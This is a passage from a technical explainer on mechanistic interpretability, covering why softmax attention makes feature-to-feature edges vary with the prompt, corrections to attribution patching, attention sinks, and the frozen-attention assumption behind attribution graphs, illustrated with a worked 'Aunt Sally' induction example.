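1. Put the replacement query or key into the attention calculation and run the real softmax.
2. Subtract the original attention weights to get the exact change in each weight.
3. Multiply these changes by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and add them up.

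In the example, this would use the true drop of 68 points instead of the predicted 18, but it would still approximate the rest of the network with its gradient.

For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes. Replacing one key changes only one score for each query, so the weight at that position follows a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of its score, and the other weights all scale by the same factor. The correction therefore doesn't need a new softmax over the whole prompt for each replaced key.

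The softmax correction recovered many of the queries and keys missed in the Barcelona test. AtP* adds a second correction for positive and negative effects that cancel, but the softmax correction accounted for most of its improvement in that test. Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components measured over many prompts. They tested few prompt pairs and only one family of models, and they checked how well the method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates the sizes of their effects.

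### Corrections since AtP*

An exact softmax does not help when two positions carry the same information. Suppose the second position that scores 4.5 is another mention of "Sally", from which the head would copy the same content. Lowering one of the two scores moves attention to the other, and the output barely changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. If $y$ is the model's output and $g_k$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to the weight on position $k$, then

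$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \ne j} A_k\, (g_j - g_k).$$

With two mentions of "Sally", both weights are near one half, where softmax is most sensitive. The gradient is still close to zero because $g_j$ and $g_k$ are equal and all other positions have tiny weights. AtP* would also give a small effect, which is correct because changing one key makes little difference. The importance of the two positions appears only when both change together.

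Edin and colleagues approximate this joint effect by halving the scores when they compute the softmax gradient, which spreads the attention over more positions. Their method, GIM, also treats the normalisation divisor as a constant and halves the double-counted credit for products such as query times key. On a benchmark for locating circuits, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best of the other methods they could compare on every task. The softmax change may not explain much of this improvement, because in their tests on input tokens, dropping it often made little difference and sometimes improved the results, while dropping either of the other two changes usually made them clearly worse.

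Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that corrections close to the patched component miss the main source of error, the nonlinear response of the network further on. They add a second-derivative term for the whole network. On a task of choosing the right name, their five-step version reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 3.5%, but on factual recall the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of their 13 comparisons, though it was designed to produce accurate circuits, not accurate effects for single heads.

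Their argument is weaker against AtP*. They measured the local curvature of MLP neurons, patched whole heads rather than separate queries and keys, and left AtP* out of their comparison. For a query or key, the downstream response includes the softmax, which AtP* computes exactly. Some error from later layers must remain, but they did not measure how much.

Other methods avoid the softmax gradient. Relevance patching, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), treats the attention pattern as a constant in the backward pass, so queries and keys get no credit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, learn which components to keep by training on many mixtures of activations from two prompts. Their method leads the official leaderboard of the same benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. A circuit that matched the full model at every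 size would score about 1, and higher scores mean that the selected parts exaggerate the behaviour. This is strong evidence that learned selection finds important components better than gradients do. Learned selection identifies which heads and connections matter, but it does not explain why a head attends where it does.

### Score changes that barely affect the pattern

Much of the variation in attention scores has little or no effect on the attention pattern. Adding the same amount to every position's score changes nothing. Changes to low scores matter little, because softmax gives those positions weights near zero. If the competitor that scores 0.5 in the original example dropped to −5.5, the weight on "Sally" would rise only from 95% to 97%. Once one position is far ahead, increasing its lead also has almost no effect.

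In a long prompt, a head that concentrates on a few positions gives almost no weight to nearly all the others, so most of its scores are in this insensitive range. These scores matter through the sum of their exponentials, as with the 1,000 positions that score 0. Small differences between individual scores usually have no effect.

A dictionary that reconstructs the residual stream, or the queries and keys, has to use part of its capacity to represent this variation. Some researchers train dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern instead. Because of softmax, the error in a reconstructed score also does not reliably predict the error in the pattern. An error of 1 in a score of −5 has little effect, while the same error in one of two tied scores changes an even split into 73% and 27%.

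### Default attention to the first token

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head always has to attend to something. When no position matches, many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first token as an outlet for surplus attention and notes that removing it can substantially degrade a model trained to rely on it. One proposed alternative adds a constant to the softmax denominator, which lets all of a head's weights approach zero.

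The value vector at the first token is often close to zero, so attending there adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the first token then works as a gate. If $A_0$ is the attention weight on the first token, the head's output is $1 - A_0$ times what it would be if the head attended only to the other positions.

Suppose we add a first token that scores 3 to the two original competitors in the "Aunt Sally" example. "Sally" gets 79% of the attention and the first token gets 18%. Without the "current token is Aunt" feature, "Sally" gets 6% and the first token gets 77%. The gate, which is the share of attention not on the first token, falls from 0.82 to 0.23, so the head is mostly switched off. The first token's score is a rough threshold that a match has to exceed before the head contributes much.

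However, attention to the first token does not always mean that a head is inactive. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers trained on images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so the heads that attended to them added almost nothing. Others had values of normal length, and heads used them to send the same content to many positions. The attention patterns looked alike, and the two kinds could be distinguished only by their values and the resulting outputs. For models that process both images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that the sink carries global information that affects the output. Treating the first token as an off position therefore requires checking the size of its value vector.

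### Why the pairs at one position are not enough

A feature can control how much attention "Sally" gets without contributing anything to the score for "Sally". Suppose a third query-side feature is active at the final "Aunt", and its pair coefficient with every feature at "Sally" is zero. It has a negative coefficient with a feature at the first token, which lowers that token's score from 6 to 3. Removing the query-side feature would return the first token's score to 6 and cut the attention to "Sally" from 79% to 18%.

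A complete list of the feature pairs behind the score for "Sally" would give this feature a contribution of zero. The list explains why the score is 4.5, but not why the head attended to "Sally" rather than the first token. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that its method decomposes each score separately and does not explain the scores' relative strength.

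Kamath and colleagues can compute the feature pairs at every position, including the negative ones, so their data would contain the missing feature. But they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter, so they look for them by hand. If each pair of positions has 10,000 feature pairs, one head attending from the end of a 1,000-token prompt has 10 million terms to search.

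## Why the edge between two features changes with the input

An attention weight scales everything a head copies from one position to another, so it also scales the effect of one feature on another. Suppose feature $c$ is active at position $j$, and a later feature $b$ reads the residual stream at position $i$. Feature $c$ adds $z_c(j)\, d_c$ to the stream at $j$. The head's OV circuit turns this into $z_c(j)\, W_{OV}\, d_c$, the attention weight $A_{ij}$ scales the result, and the encoder vector $e_b$ reads it at position $i$. The contribution of $c$ to $b$ is therefore

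$$z_c(j)\; A_{ij}\; o_{cb}, \qquad \text{where } o_{cb} = e_b^\top W_{OV}\, d_c .$$

The OV weight $o_{cb}$ depends only on the model's weights and the dictionaries, so the edge would be linear without the attention weight. As before, the contribution is calculated before $b$'s threshold and leaves out normalisation. If several heads connect the two positions, their contributions add. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the same expression, including the attention weight, for the whole vector at position $j$.

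### The "Sally" edge in three contexts

In the "Aunt Sally" example, suppose a "Sally" feature is active at strength 2 on the token "Sally", and its OV weight to a "say Sally" feature at the final "Aunt" is 0.8. The "Sally" feature does not affect the attention score, so the attention weights are the ones computed earlier.

| | Attention to "Sally" | Contribution to "say Sally" |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 95.4% | 2 × 0.954 × 0.8 = 1.53 |
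| Another position also scores 4.5 | 48.8% | 2 × 0.488 × 0.8 = 0.78 |
| "Current token is Aunt" removed | 27.4% | 2 × 0.274 × 0.8 = 0.44 |

The source activation and the OV weight are the same in all three rows. If "say Sally" had no other inputs and needed an input of more than 1 to become active, it would be active only in the first row.

In GPT-2 small, Ge and colleagues observed an edge that changes with the input. An opening-bracket feature drives a later feature that is active inside square brackets, and on average 83.8% of its contribution passes through a single head. Tokens just after the bracket attend to it strongly, but this attention weakens as the sentence continues, so the bracket feature contributes less to later tokens.

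### Value term and pattern term

Let $y$ be the activation of any feature in the prompt. By the product rule, a small change in $y$ changes the contribution of $c$ to $b$ at the rate

$$\underbrace{o_{cb}\, A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial z_c(j)}{\partial y}}_{\text{value term}} \;+\; \underbrace{o_{cb}\, z_c(j)\, \frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial y}}_{\text{pattern term}} .$$

The value term covers changes in what the head copies when its attention is held fixed, and the pattern term covers changes in how much it attends to fixed content.

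Two features at the token "Sally" show the difference between the value term and the pattern term. Raising the "Sally" feature by one unit adds 0.76 to the input of "say Sally", all through the value term. Raising "previous token was Aunt" by one unit adds 2 to the attention score. The softmax derivative converts this into 0.088 more attention, which adds 0.14 to the input of "say Sally". If we assume that this feature has an OV weight of zero to "say Sally", all of that 0.14 comes through the pattern term. Removing "previous token was Aunt" would lower the contribution of the "Sally" feature from 1.53 to 0.44, but a graph with only value terms would have no edge from "previous token was Aunt" to "say Sally" through this head.

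A feature can also affect both the attention weight and what the head writes through its OV weights. Suppose "first name" has an OV weight of 0.4 to a "say a name" feature. In the version of the prompt that ends in "Uncle", "first name" has an activation of 1 and the attention weight is 0.274, so it contributes 0.11. Doubling its activation also raises the score for "Sally" from 0.5 to 1.0 and the attention weight to 0.384, so the contribution rises to 0.31. If the edge were linear, the contribution would double, but it grows by a factor of 2.8 even though nothing else in the prompt has changed.

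So far this covers one edge, but shifting attention towards one position takes it away from others. Let $V_m$ be what position $m$ would contribute to $b$ if it got all the attention, and let $\bar V = \sum_m A_{im} V_m$ be what the head actually contributes. For a feature $c$ at an earlier position $j$, the total effect through the head is

$$\frac{\partial \bar V}{\partial z_c(j)} = A_{ij}\, o_{cb} + A_{ij}\, (V_j - \bar V) \sum_a z_a(i)\, w_{ac} .$$

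The final sum is how much one unit of $c$ adds to the score. Even when this sum is large, the pattern term is zero if $V_j = \bar V$, as in attention self-repair between two mentions of "Sally".

The pattern term can be large in real models, at least under intervention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured it as the part of an effect that disappears when all later attention patterns are frozen. They copied a learned direction of the residual stream from one prompt's run into another's, and compared the effect with that of copying the whole vector. At most sites inside the network, directions trained to produce a particular answer had a larger effect than the whole vector, and the effect came mostly through attention. Training selected these directions for their large effects, so they are poor evidence of how much of a model's ordinary computation depends on the pattern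 term.

### The argument against a closed linear circuit

In a closed linear circuit, the activation of every feature $b$ in the set follows from the others by

$$z_b(i) = \theta_b\Bigl( \sum_{c} \sum_{j \le i} k_{cb}(i-j)\, z_c(j) \Bigr),$$

where $\theta_b$ adds a constant and applies $b$'s own threshold. The weights $k_{cb}$ may depend on the distance between the two tokens but on nothing else in the prompt. Ge and colleagues define a very similar object, the linear computation graph, but they add that its edges are linear "under fixed attention scores". That condition ties the weights to a single prompt. Without it, the argument against a closed linear circuit runs as follows.

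1. The circuit needs a single weight for each pair of features at each distance, and the weight must hold on every prompt.
2. Features at different positions can affect each other directly only through heads, and the weight of an edge through a head is $A_{ij}\, o_{cb}$.
3. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ depends on the features at both positions through the score, and on the features at every competing position through softmax.
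4. Two prompts can therefore have the same source feature at the same distance and still need different weights. In the table above, the weight is 0.76 in the original prompt and 0.39 when another position also scores 4.5.

A fixed weight for the "Sally" feature still doesn't work if we add linear edges to "say Sally" from the features that control attention. Suppose the head treats "Uncle" just as it treats "Aunt", and consider four prompts. "Aunt Sally … Aunt" and "Uncle Sally … Uncle" contain a match, so "say Sally" gets 1.53 in each, or 3.05 in total (before rounding). "Aunt Sally … Uncle" and "Uncle Sally … Aunt" contain no match, so it gets 0.44 in each, or 0.88 in total. Both pairs contain the same features overall, only in different combinations, so any sum of linear edges would give them the same total.

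Ameisen and colleagues describe the same restriction, which they call a parallelogram constraint, for features that add numbers. A feature that sums linear edges and is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4. The models they studied avoid this constraint with intermediate features that each respond to particular combinations of digits. A circuit could similarly have one feature for "Aunt" matched with "Aunt" and another for "Uncle" matched with "Uncle". But such a feature needs both pieces of information at one position, and only a head can move the earlier one there, which reintroduces an attention weight.

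The argument does not apply to heads whose patterns depend only on position. If a head always puts nearly all its attention on the previous token, its attention weight is nearly constant and its edges are nearly linear. Ge and colleagues found such a head in GPT-2 small, where features carrying positional information explain much of the attention to the previous token. But a head that moves content by one token isn't necessarily positional. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally", and that most of these heads' scores come from matches between first-name features and features for a title before a name, although they did not examine the role of position.

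### How the degree grows with depth

Removing softmax would not make attention linear. Theorists study a version without it, called lightning self-attention, in which the score itself serves as the attention weight. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, note that the output of such a layer is cubic in its input:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \bigl(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\bigr)\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

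The query-side vector appears once, and the key-side vector appears twice, because the head uses it for both the score and the value. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (2026) writes out the coefficients of this polynomial, which come from products of one attention coefficient and one value coefficient. In terms of features, the contribution to $b$ becomes a sum of triples,

$$z_a(i)\, z_c(j)\, z_{c'}(j)\; w_{ac}\, o_{c'b},$$

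where $c'$ is the feature that the head copies. "Current token is Aunt", "previous token was Aunt" and "Sally" form one triple, which would contribute 2 × 2 × 2 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 6.4.

A second layer multiplies three vectors that are each cubic, so its output has degree 9. $L$ layers reach degree $3^L$, which is 27 for three layers and 531,441 for twelve, the depth of GPT-2 small. The formula that Henry and colleagues derive also involves more positions as layers are added. Each output is a sum over single positions for one layer, over all choices of four positions for two layers, and over all choices of thirteen for three. With 100 tokens, two layers give 100 million choices.

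These networks have no MLP layers or residual connections. Residual connections would add terms of lower degree, and softmax would make the function non-polynomial, so no finite list of products could reproduce it exactly. In practice, a feature circuit can avoid much of the growth by describing the residual stream in terms of features again after each layer. Each step then covers only one layer but still involves a product of three activations and a softmax. Transcoder features avoid less of the growth, because content can pass through several heads between one transcoder feature and the next.

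### Three ways to restore fixed weights

If each pair of features is a node, the attention score is linear in the nodes, which shows why a position scored highly. But the edge from a pair to feature $b$ still passes through softmax, so its weight depends on the scores of the other positions. Lightning attention has no softmax, so nodes for triples of features would make the whole step linear. With 100 active features at each position, one head would then need a million triples for every pair of positions.

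We can linearise around one prompt in two ways. The first is to hold one factor constant, which gives the right total but the wrong changes. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, this means writing $f(x) \approx 3x$, which gives exactly 9 at $x = 3$ but predicts 9.3 at $x = 3.1$, where the true value is 9.61. The second is to use the derivative, which predicts small changes but does not account for the total. Here the derivative is 6, so it predicts an increase of 0.6 from $x = 3$ to $x = 3.1$, close to the true 0.61, but multiplying it by 3 gives 18 instead of 9.

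Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the constant-factor approach to whole language models with up to 70 billion parameters. He froze the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear part of each MLP gate at their values on one prompt. This left one matrix per input token, and together the matrices reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary derivative did not reproduce the output. But the matrices are accurate only for the exact prompt that produced them, so even a nearby input needs its own set.

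Freezing a head's attention pattern keeps the value term and drops the pattern term. Ameisen and colleagues compare their one-prompt model, which freezes attention, to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near a point and diverges further away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation has the correct slope at that point, whereas a model with frozen attention can mispredict the effects of even very small changes.

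Using the full derivative restores the pattern term, but only for small changes. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. When the score is near 1, the error could plausibly be as large as the estimate. If "previous token was Aunt" is removed, the first-order estimate of the drop in input to "say Sally" is 0.28 and the second-order term adds 0.51, for a score of 1.8. Even the corrected estimate of 0.80 is below the true drop of 1.09. The score is a useful warning, but it also has to be recomputed for each prompt.

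Averaging over many prompts gives one number per edge, but that number depends on the mix of prompts. The "Sally" feature contributes 0.92 on average over the three contexts in the table, but it doesn't contribute that amount in any of them. If 1% of prompts contained the match and the rest looked like the third row, the average would be 0.45, barely above the 0.44 without a match. Separate averages for prompts with and without the match would be more informative, but a researcher would first have to know which match the head responds to.

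Ameisen and colleagues use averages for edges within one position, where the weight is fixed and only the activations vary. They multiply each weight by the source feature's average activation, with tokens counting more in the average when the target feature is strongly active. This made the connections of their game-name feature much easier to interpret. However, some connections with tiny weights moved far up the ranking because the two features often occur together. The method also handles inhibition poorly, since a feature that keeps another inactive is rarely active alongside it. Averages over attention would have the same problems, and the weight would also vary with the input.

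### Why transcoders work for MLP layers

An MLP layer also combines features nonlinearly, but transcoders give it fixed edges by moving the nonlinearity into the nodes. Ge and colleagues explain that a transcoder has much the same structure as the MLP it replaces, except that sparsity makes its units interpretable. A combination such as "negation and negative sentiment" can then have its own feature.

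This works because an MLP layer reads only one position, so a dictionary can learn from input and output vectors one token at a time. An attention layer's output at the final "Aunt" also depends on the vectors at "Sally" and at every position competing with it for attention. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention* that the residual stream at a single position is not enough to fully predict that output.

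A replacement for an attention layer therefore has to read the whole context. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to mimic the original layer, treating each new head as a feature. Some heads performed recognisable behaviours such as induction, but the results were messy and the researchers could not fix the training problems. They had more success with multitoken transcoders, whose features move between positions using combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. These transcoders take the patterns as given, so they do not explain how the patterns arise. More recently, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a sparse replacement for attention layers.

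Replacing an attention head can make it simpler and easier to name, but the edges into its attention pattern remain nonlinear. Even a perfect replacement head's attention weight would still depend on products of features and, if it uses softmax, on the scores at other positions, so the head would not work like a transcoder feature.

### Prompt-independent weights through attention

Researchers can still compute the fixed part of an edge through attention. For a feature $c$ whose content passes through two heads in turn, the contribution to $b$ is

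$$z_c\, A^{(1)} A^{(2)}\; \bigl(e_b^\top W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} d_c\bigr),$$

and the part in brackets is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that such weights exist, but that both the source activation and the attention patterns scale them on each prompt, which makes them harder to analyse. Each additional head adds another varying factor. Two attention weights of 0.95 let through 90% of the fixed weight, and two of 0.27 let through only 7%.

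The fixed weight $o_{cb}$ limits how much the contribution through one head can vary. An attention weight lies between zero and one, so the contribution per unit of source activation lies between zero and $o_{cb}$ and never changes sign. The total across several heads can change sign. If two heads connect the same features with OV weights of 0.8 and −0.5, the total can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8, depending on where each head attends, so the same feature could promote $b$ on one prompt and suppress it on another.

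Ameisen and colleagues leave attention out of their basic prompt-independent weights. They consider computing a separate weight for every possible head, but note that these weights would be useful only alongside an account of what determines where each head attends, and would miss interactions that pass through several heads in sequence. Ideally, they say, circuit research would find interpretable units joined by interpretable edges that hold on all inputs, but they acknowledge that their own graphs hold only locally. They think closing this gap will probably require dictionaries that learn attentional features or replacement heads.

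## Explaining value paths with the attention pattern held fixed

The weight of an edge through attention is constant only while the attention pattern is fixed, so most researchers who build feature circuits leave out how the pattern is computed. They run the model on one prompt, record every head's attention weights, and treat them as constants. They then trace value paths, the routes through OV circuits that carry a feature's content to later features.

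### A two-step plan from 2021

This practice is older than feature circuits. Elhage and colleagues used it in December 2021 to study small attention-only models. As Ameisen and colleagues describe the approach, researchers first explain what the model does given its attention patterns, then explain why it attends where it does. The first step is fairly easy in an attention-only model because, if the patterns are fixed and normalisation is ignored, the model's output scores are a linear function of its token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues also took the second step, for instance by describing both the QK and OV circuits of the " Ralph" heads.

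Researchers who later built circuits from transcoder features kept the first step and mostly postponed the second. Freezing attention was already an established method when researchers first tried to train dictionaries to find interpretable features in QK circuits, so the results of those attempts cannot be the reason for it.

### Tracing back through OV circuits

Dunefsky and colleagues give a simpler reason for holding the attention pattern fixed. An earlier feature can affect a head's output through both the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and the combined effect can be very nonlinear. They therefore treat the attention weights as fixed, which they call standard practice. (Their paper calls these weights scores, but they are the values after softmax.) They concede that this hides how features contribute to the pattern, but argue that knowing what a head copies is already very useful, even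 without knowing why it attends where it does.

Their method starts from a feature $b$ that is active at position $i$ and works backwards:

1. For every earlier transcoder feature at position $i$, compute its contribution to $b$, which is its activation times a fixed weight. For every earlier head and every position $j$ it can attend to, compute the contribution $A_{ij}\, e_b^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$.
2. Keep only the largest contributions.
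3. If one of these comes from a transcoder feature, continue from that feature's encoder vector. If it comes from a head, move to position $j$ and continue with the vector $A_{ij} W_{OV}^\top e_b$, which plays the same role as an encoder vector.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then merge the resulting paths into a graph.

When the trace reaches a head, it continues at the position the head attends to and never follows the query or the key. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a trace from "say Sally" at the final "Aunt" passes through the head to the token "Sally", and then to whatever activated the "Sally" feature. The two Aunt features are not on this path, even though the head attends to "Sally" because they match.

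The vector $W_{OV}^\top e_b$ is also useful without a prompt. Its dot product with a token's embedding gives the effect the token would have on $b$ if the head gave it full attention. The attention weight multiplies all of these effects by the same positive number, so for a single head, their ranking is the same on every prompt, although their sizes are not. Suppose the OV weight to "say Sally" is 0.8 for the "Sally" feature and 0.4 for another feature that could be active at the same position. Per unit of activation, the "Sally" feature has twice the effect of the other, whether the position gets 95% of the attention or 27%.

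### The "greater-than" case

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method on a behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model tends to continue with a number greater than 37. Hanna and colleagues had shown that MLP layer 10 plays an important part in this behaviour and had examined its neurons.

On a single prompt, the trace led to transcoder features in layer 10, which received their input from earlier features through one head in layer 9. The researchers then generated all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and picked out the layer-10 features whose activations varied the most. On these prompts, those features' strongest inputs through the head came from layer-0 features that respond to two-digit numbers.

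They also ranked the layer-0 features by their fixed weights through the same head, without using attention weights or activations from any prompt. Two-digit numbers were again among the top tokens, which surprised them because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The most variable layer-10 features responded to start years in a certain range, raising the probability of later years and lowering that of earlier ones.

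The transcoder gave a compact but incomplete description of the layer. When the researchers removed all but a few units, the transcoder features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. This held for up to 23 features. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th, which raised all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

Freezing attention probably loses little in this example. The 100 prompts differ only in the number, and the start year is always in the same place. An explanation of the answer therefore mainly needs to cover what the head copies. The OV circuit is enough to show how "37" leads to higher numbers, but not why the head attends to the start year, which would matter more if the prompt mentioned several years. Dunefsky and colleagues list the fixed patterns as a limitation and suggest extending transcoders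 to approximate the attention softmax.

### The alternative of a full gradient

Not everyone who built feature circuits in 2024 froze attention. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked with Pythia-70M and trained SAEs on its residual stream, its MLP outputs and its attention outputs. In the simplest case, they estimate the importance of an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ as

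$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\; \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\; (u' - u).$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the model's output, such as the difference between the log probabilities of "is" and "are", and $u'$ is the activation of the earlier node on a second prompt. If there is only one prompt, $u' = 0$.

Marks and colleagues describe blocking only the gradients through the SAE error terms, and they add a correction to keep gradients to earlier nodes exact. They do not mention freezing attention patterns, so their gradients appear to run through the softmax. An edge into an attention-output feature would then include both the value term and the pattern term.

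Such a graph can include features that steer attention, but it does not separate steering from copying. One of their circuits chooses the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". It contains features for the subject's number and for the start of the relative clause, and attention carries the number to the end of the clause. A relative-clause feature could help by directing a head to the subject or by supplying content that the head copies, and the edge weight adds the two effects together.

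Which features get credit also depends on the choice of prompts. In this experiment, the two prompts differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. A feature that is equally active on both has $u' - u = 0$ and gets no credit, even if it determines where a head attends.

Full gradients also bring back the problem of saturated attention. Marks and colleagues reduce it with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the two activations. In the "Aunt Sally" example, attention dropped by 68 percentage points. An ordinary gradient predicted a drop of 18, while averaging over ten points predicts 71. In Marks and colleagues' own experiments, the ordinary gradient was mostly accurate, except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated effects and averaging helped considerably. Averaging takes more compute, which was practical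 because they studied small models.

These edges rank components by their estimated effect on the output. They do not add up to the activation of the feature they point to, because differentiating a product assigns credit to each factor separately. To get edges that add up, Ameisen and colleagues held the attention pattern fixed.

### How frozen attention gives an exact sum

Ameisen and colleagues explain a model's output on one prompt with an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active transcoder features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the possible outputs. To build the graph, they first construct a version of the model that is specific to the prompt:

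1. They replace each MLP layer with transcoder features and add the reconstruction error on this prompt as a constant. The layer's output is now a sum of decoder vectors scaled by activations, plus a constant.
2. They replace each normalisation denominator with its recorded value, so that normalisation becomes multiplication by a constant.
3. They replace each attention weight with its recorded value, so that a head's output becomes a fixed weighted sum of the vectors it reads.

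Now take a feature $t$ and its pre-activation $h_t$, which is its input before the threshold. This is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the normalised residual stream. The stream contains the token's embedding, the outputs of earlier features, error terms and the outputs of heads. Each head output is a fixed linear function of the residual stream at other positions, which consists of the same kinds of parts. Expanding the head outputs again and again eventually leaves only embeddings, features and errors. Ignoring constant biases,

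$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of source $s$ (or 1 for an embedding or an error term). The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the paths from $s$ to $t$ through residual connections and OV circuits, and each head on a path multiplies that path by its recorded attention weight. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is the product $a_s w_{s \to t}$, so the incoming edges add up exactly to the pre-activation. The only nonlinearities left in the model are the features' own thresholds.

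All three replacements are necessary. If the attention weights could change, the sum would contain products of features from different positions, and there would be no single correct way to divide the credit between them. If the normalisation denominators could also vary, every source would affect the size of every other source's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues say they freeze these terms mainly because doing so makes attribution well defined.

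Freezing the attention pattern also makes the graph practical to compute. One backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming edges, provided the frozen quantities are treated as constants. The total computation is proportional to the number of active features. A short prompt can still produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, typically to about 10% of its nodes and 0.2% of its edges.

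Suppose the "say Sally" feature has three inputs in the "Aunt Sally" example. The "Sally" feature contributes 1.53 through the head, "expects a name" contributes 0.30 directly, and an error term contributes 0.10. The total input to "say Sally" is exactly the sum of these, 1.93, which is above its activation threshold of 1.

| | Input to "say Sally" with frozen attention | Input with attention recomputed |
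|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| "Sally" feature removed | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Current token is Aunt" removed | 1.93 | 0.84 |

The graph is exact for the original prompt. It is also correct when the "Sally" feature is removed, because that feature does not affect the attention score. When "current token is Aunt" is removed, the graph predicts no change, but the real input would fall below the threshold and "say Sally" would become inactive.

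The graphs can be very informative about the many behaviours that depend mainly on what heads copy. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as 9 + 9 would give. They warn against reading too much into this match, because inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

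### What the faithfulness tests measured

The graph can misdescribe the real mechanism even when the sum is exact, so Ameisen and colleagues compared their replacement models with the originals in several ways.

The first test ran the transcoders without error corrections or frozen attention. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version, with 10 million features, agreed with the original model on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. The test excluded very easy predictions by using only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Heads computed their attention patterns as usual, so the 50% figure measures the quality of the transcoders, not the effect of freezing attention.

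With errors restored and attention frozen, the prompt-specific model matches the original exactly, but only because it is built to. As a better test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the residual stream or a feature in both models and compared the effects in later layers. One layer after the perturbation, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the missing normalisation denominators are part of the cause.

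They also tested whether the graphs predict which features influence each other. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, including indirect paths. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the important connections among those they can represent.

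None of these tests isolates the effect of freezing attention. In the perturbation comparison, the researchers froze the attention patterns in the original model too, as they mention in an appendix footnote, and they kept the patterns fixed in the experiments that tested individual graphs. Any effect a feature has through attention patterns is therefore missing from both the prediction and the result it is compared with. The figures measure how well the transcoders replace the MLP layers when attention patterns are fixed.

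Ameisen and colleagues also point out that with frozen attention, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge was calculated from the same fixed weights. The experiment is informative because it tests whether the effects then spread along longer chains as the graph predicts.

Freezing would be fairly simple to test directly. A researcher could remove a feature from the original model twice, once with the recorded attention patterns and once with patterns recomputed after the removal. The difference between the two results is the feature's effect through the attention patterns. Tanyel and Ayvaz made this kind of comparison, but with directions trained to have large effects. Repeating it with features from ordinary attribution graphs would show how much those graphs typically miss.

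### Prompts where the graphs miss the explanation

Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. They also found many prompts for which freezing the attention pattern made the graphs "essentially useless". They discuss two such prompts in detail and suspect the same limitation in a third case, where the model completes an acronym.

| Prompt and answer | What the graph contains | What the graph omits |
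|---|---|---|
| The "Aunt Sally" prompt, completed with "Sally" | Direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output | The match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" |
| A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, answered with "B" for 1945 | A feature for tokens that follow "(B)", a direct path from the token "B", and features that promote the answer "B" | How the model selected 1945 over 1776 and 1865 |
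| "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", completed with "DAG" | Paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their initials to "DAG" | Any influence of "National" on attention patterns |

For "Aunt Sally", the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. This is true, but it would also be true of a model that copied a random name from the text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be seen as a step backward, because earlier methods had already explained how induction heads find the right token in two-layer models.

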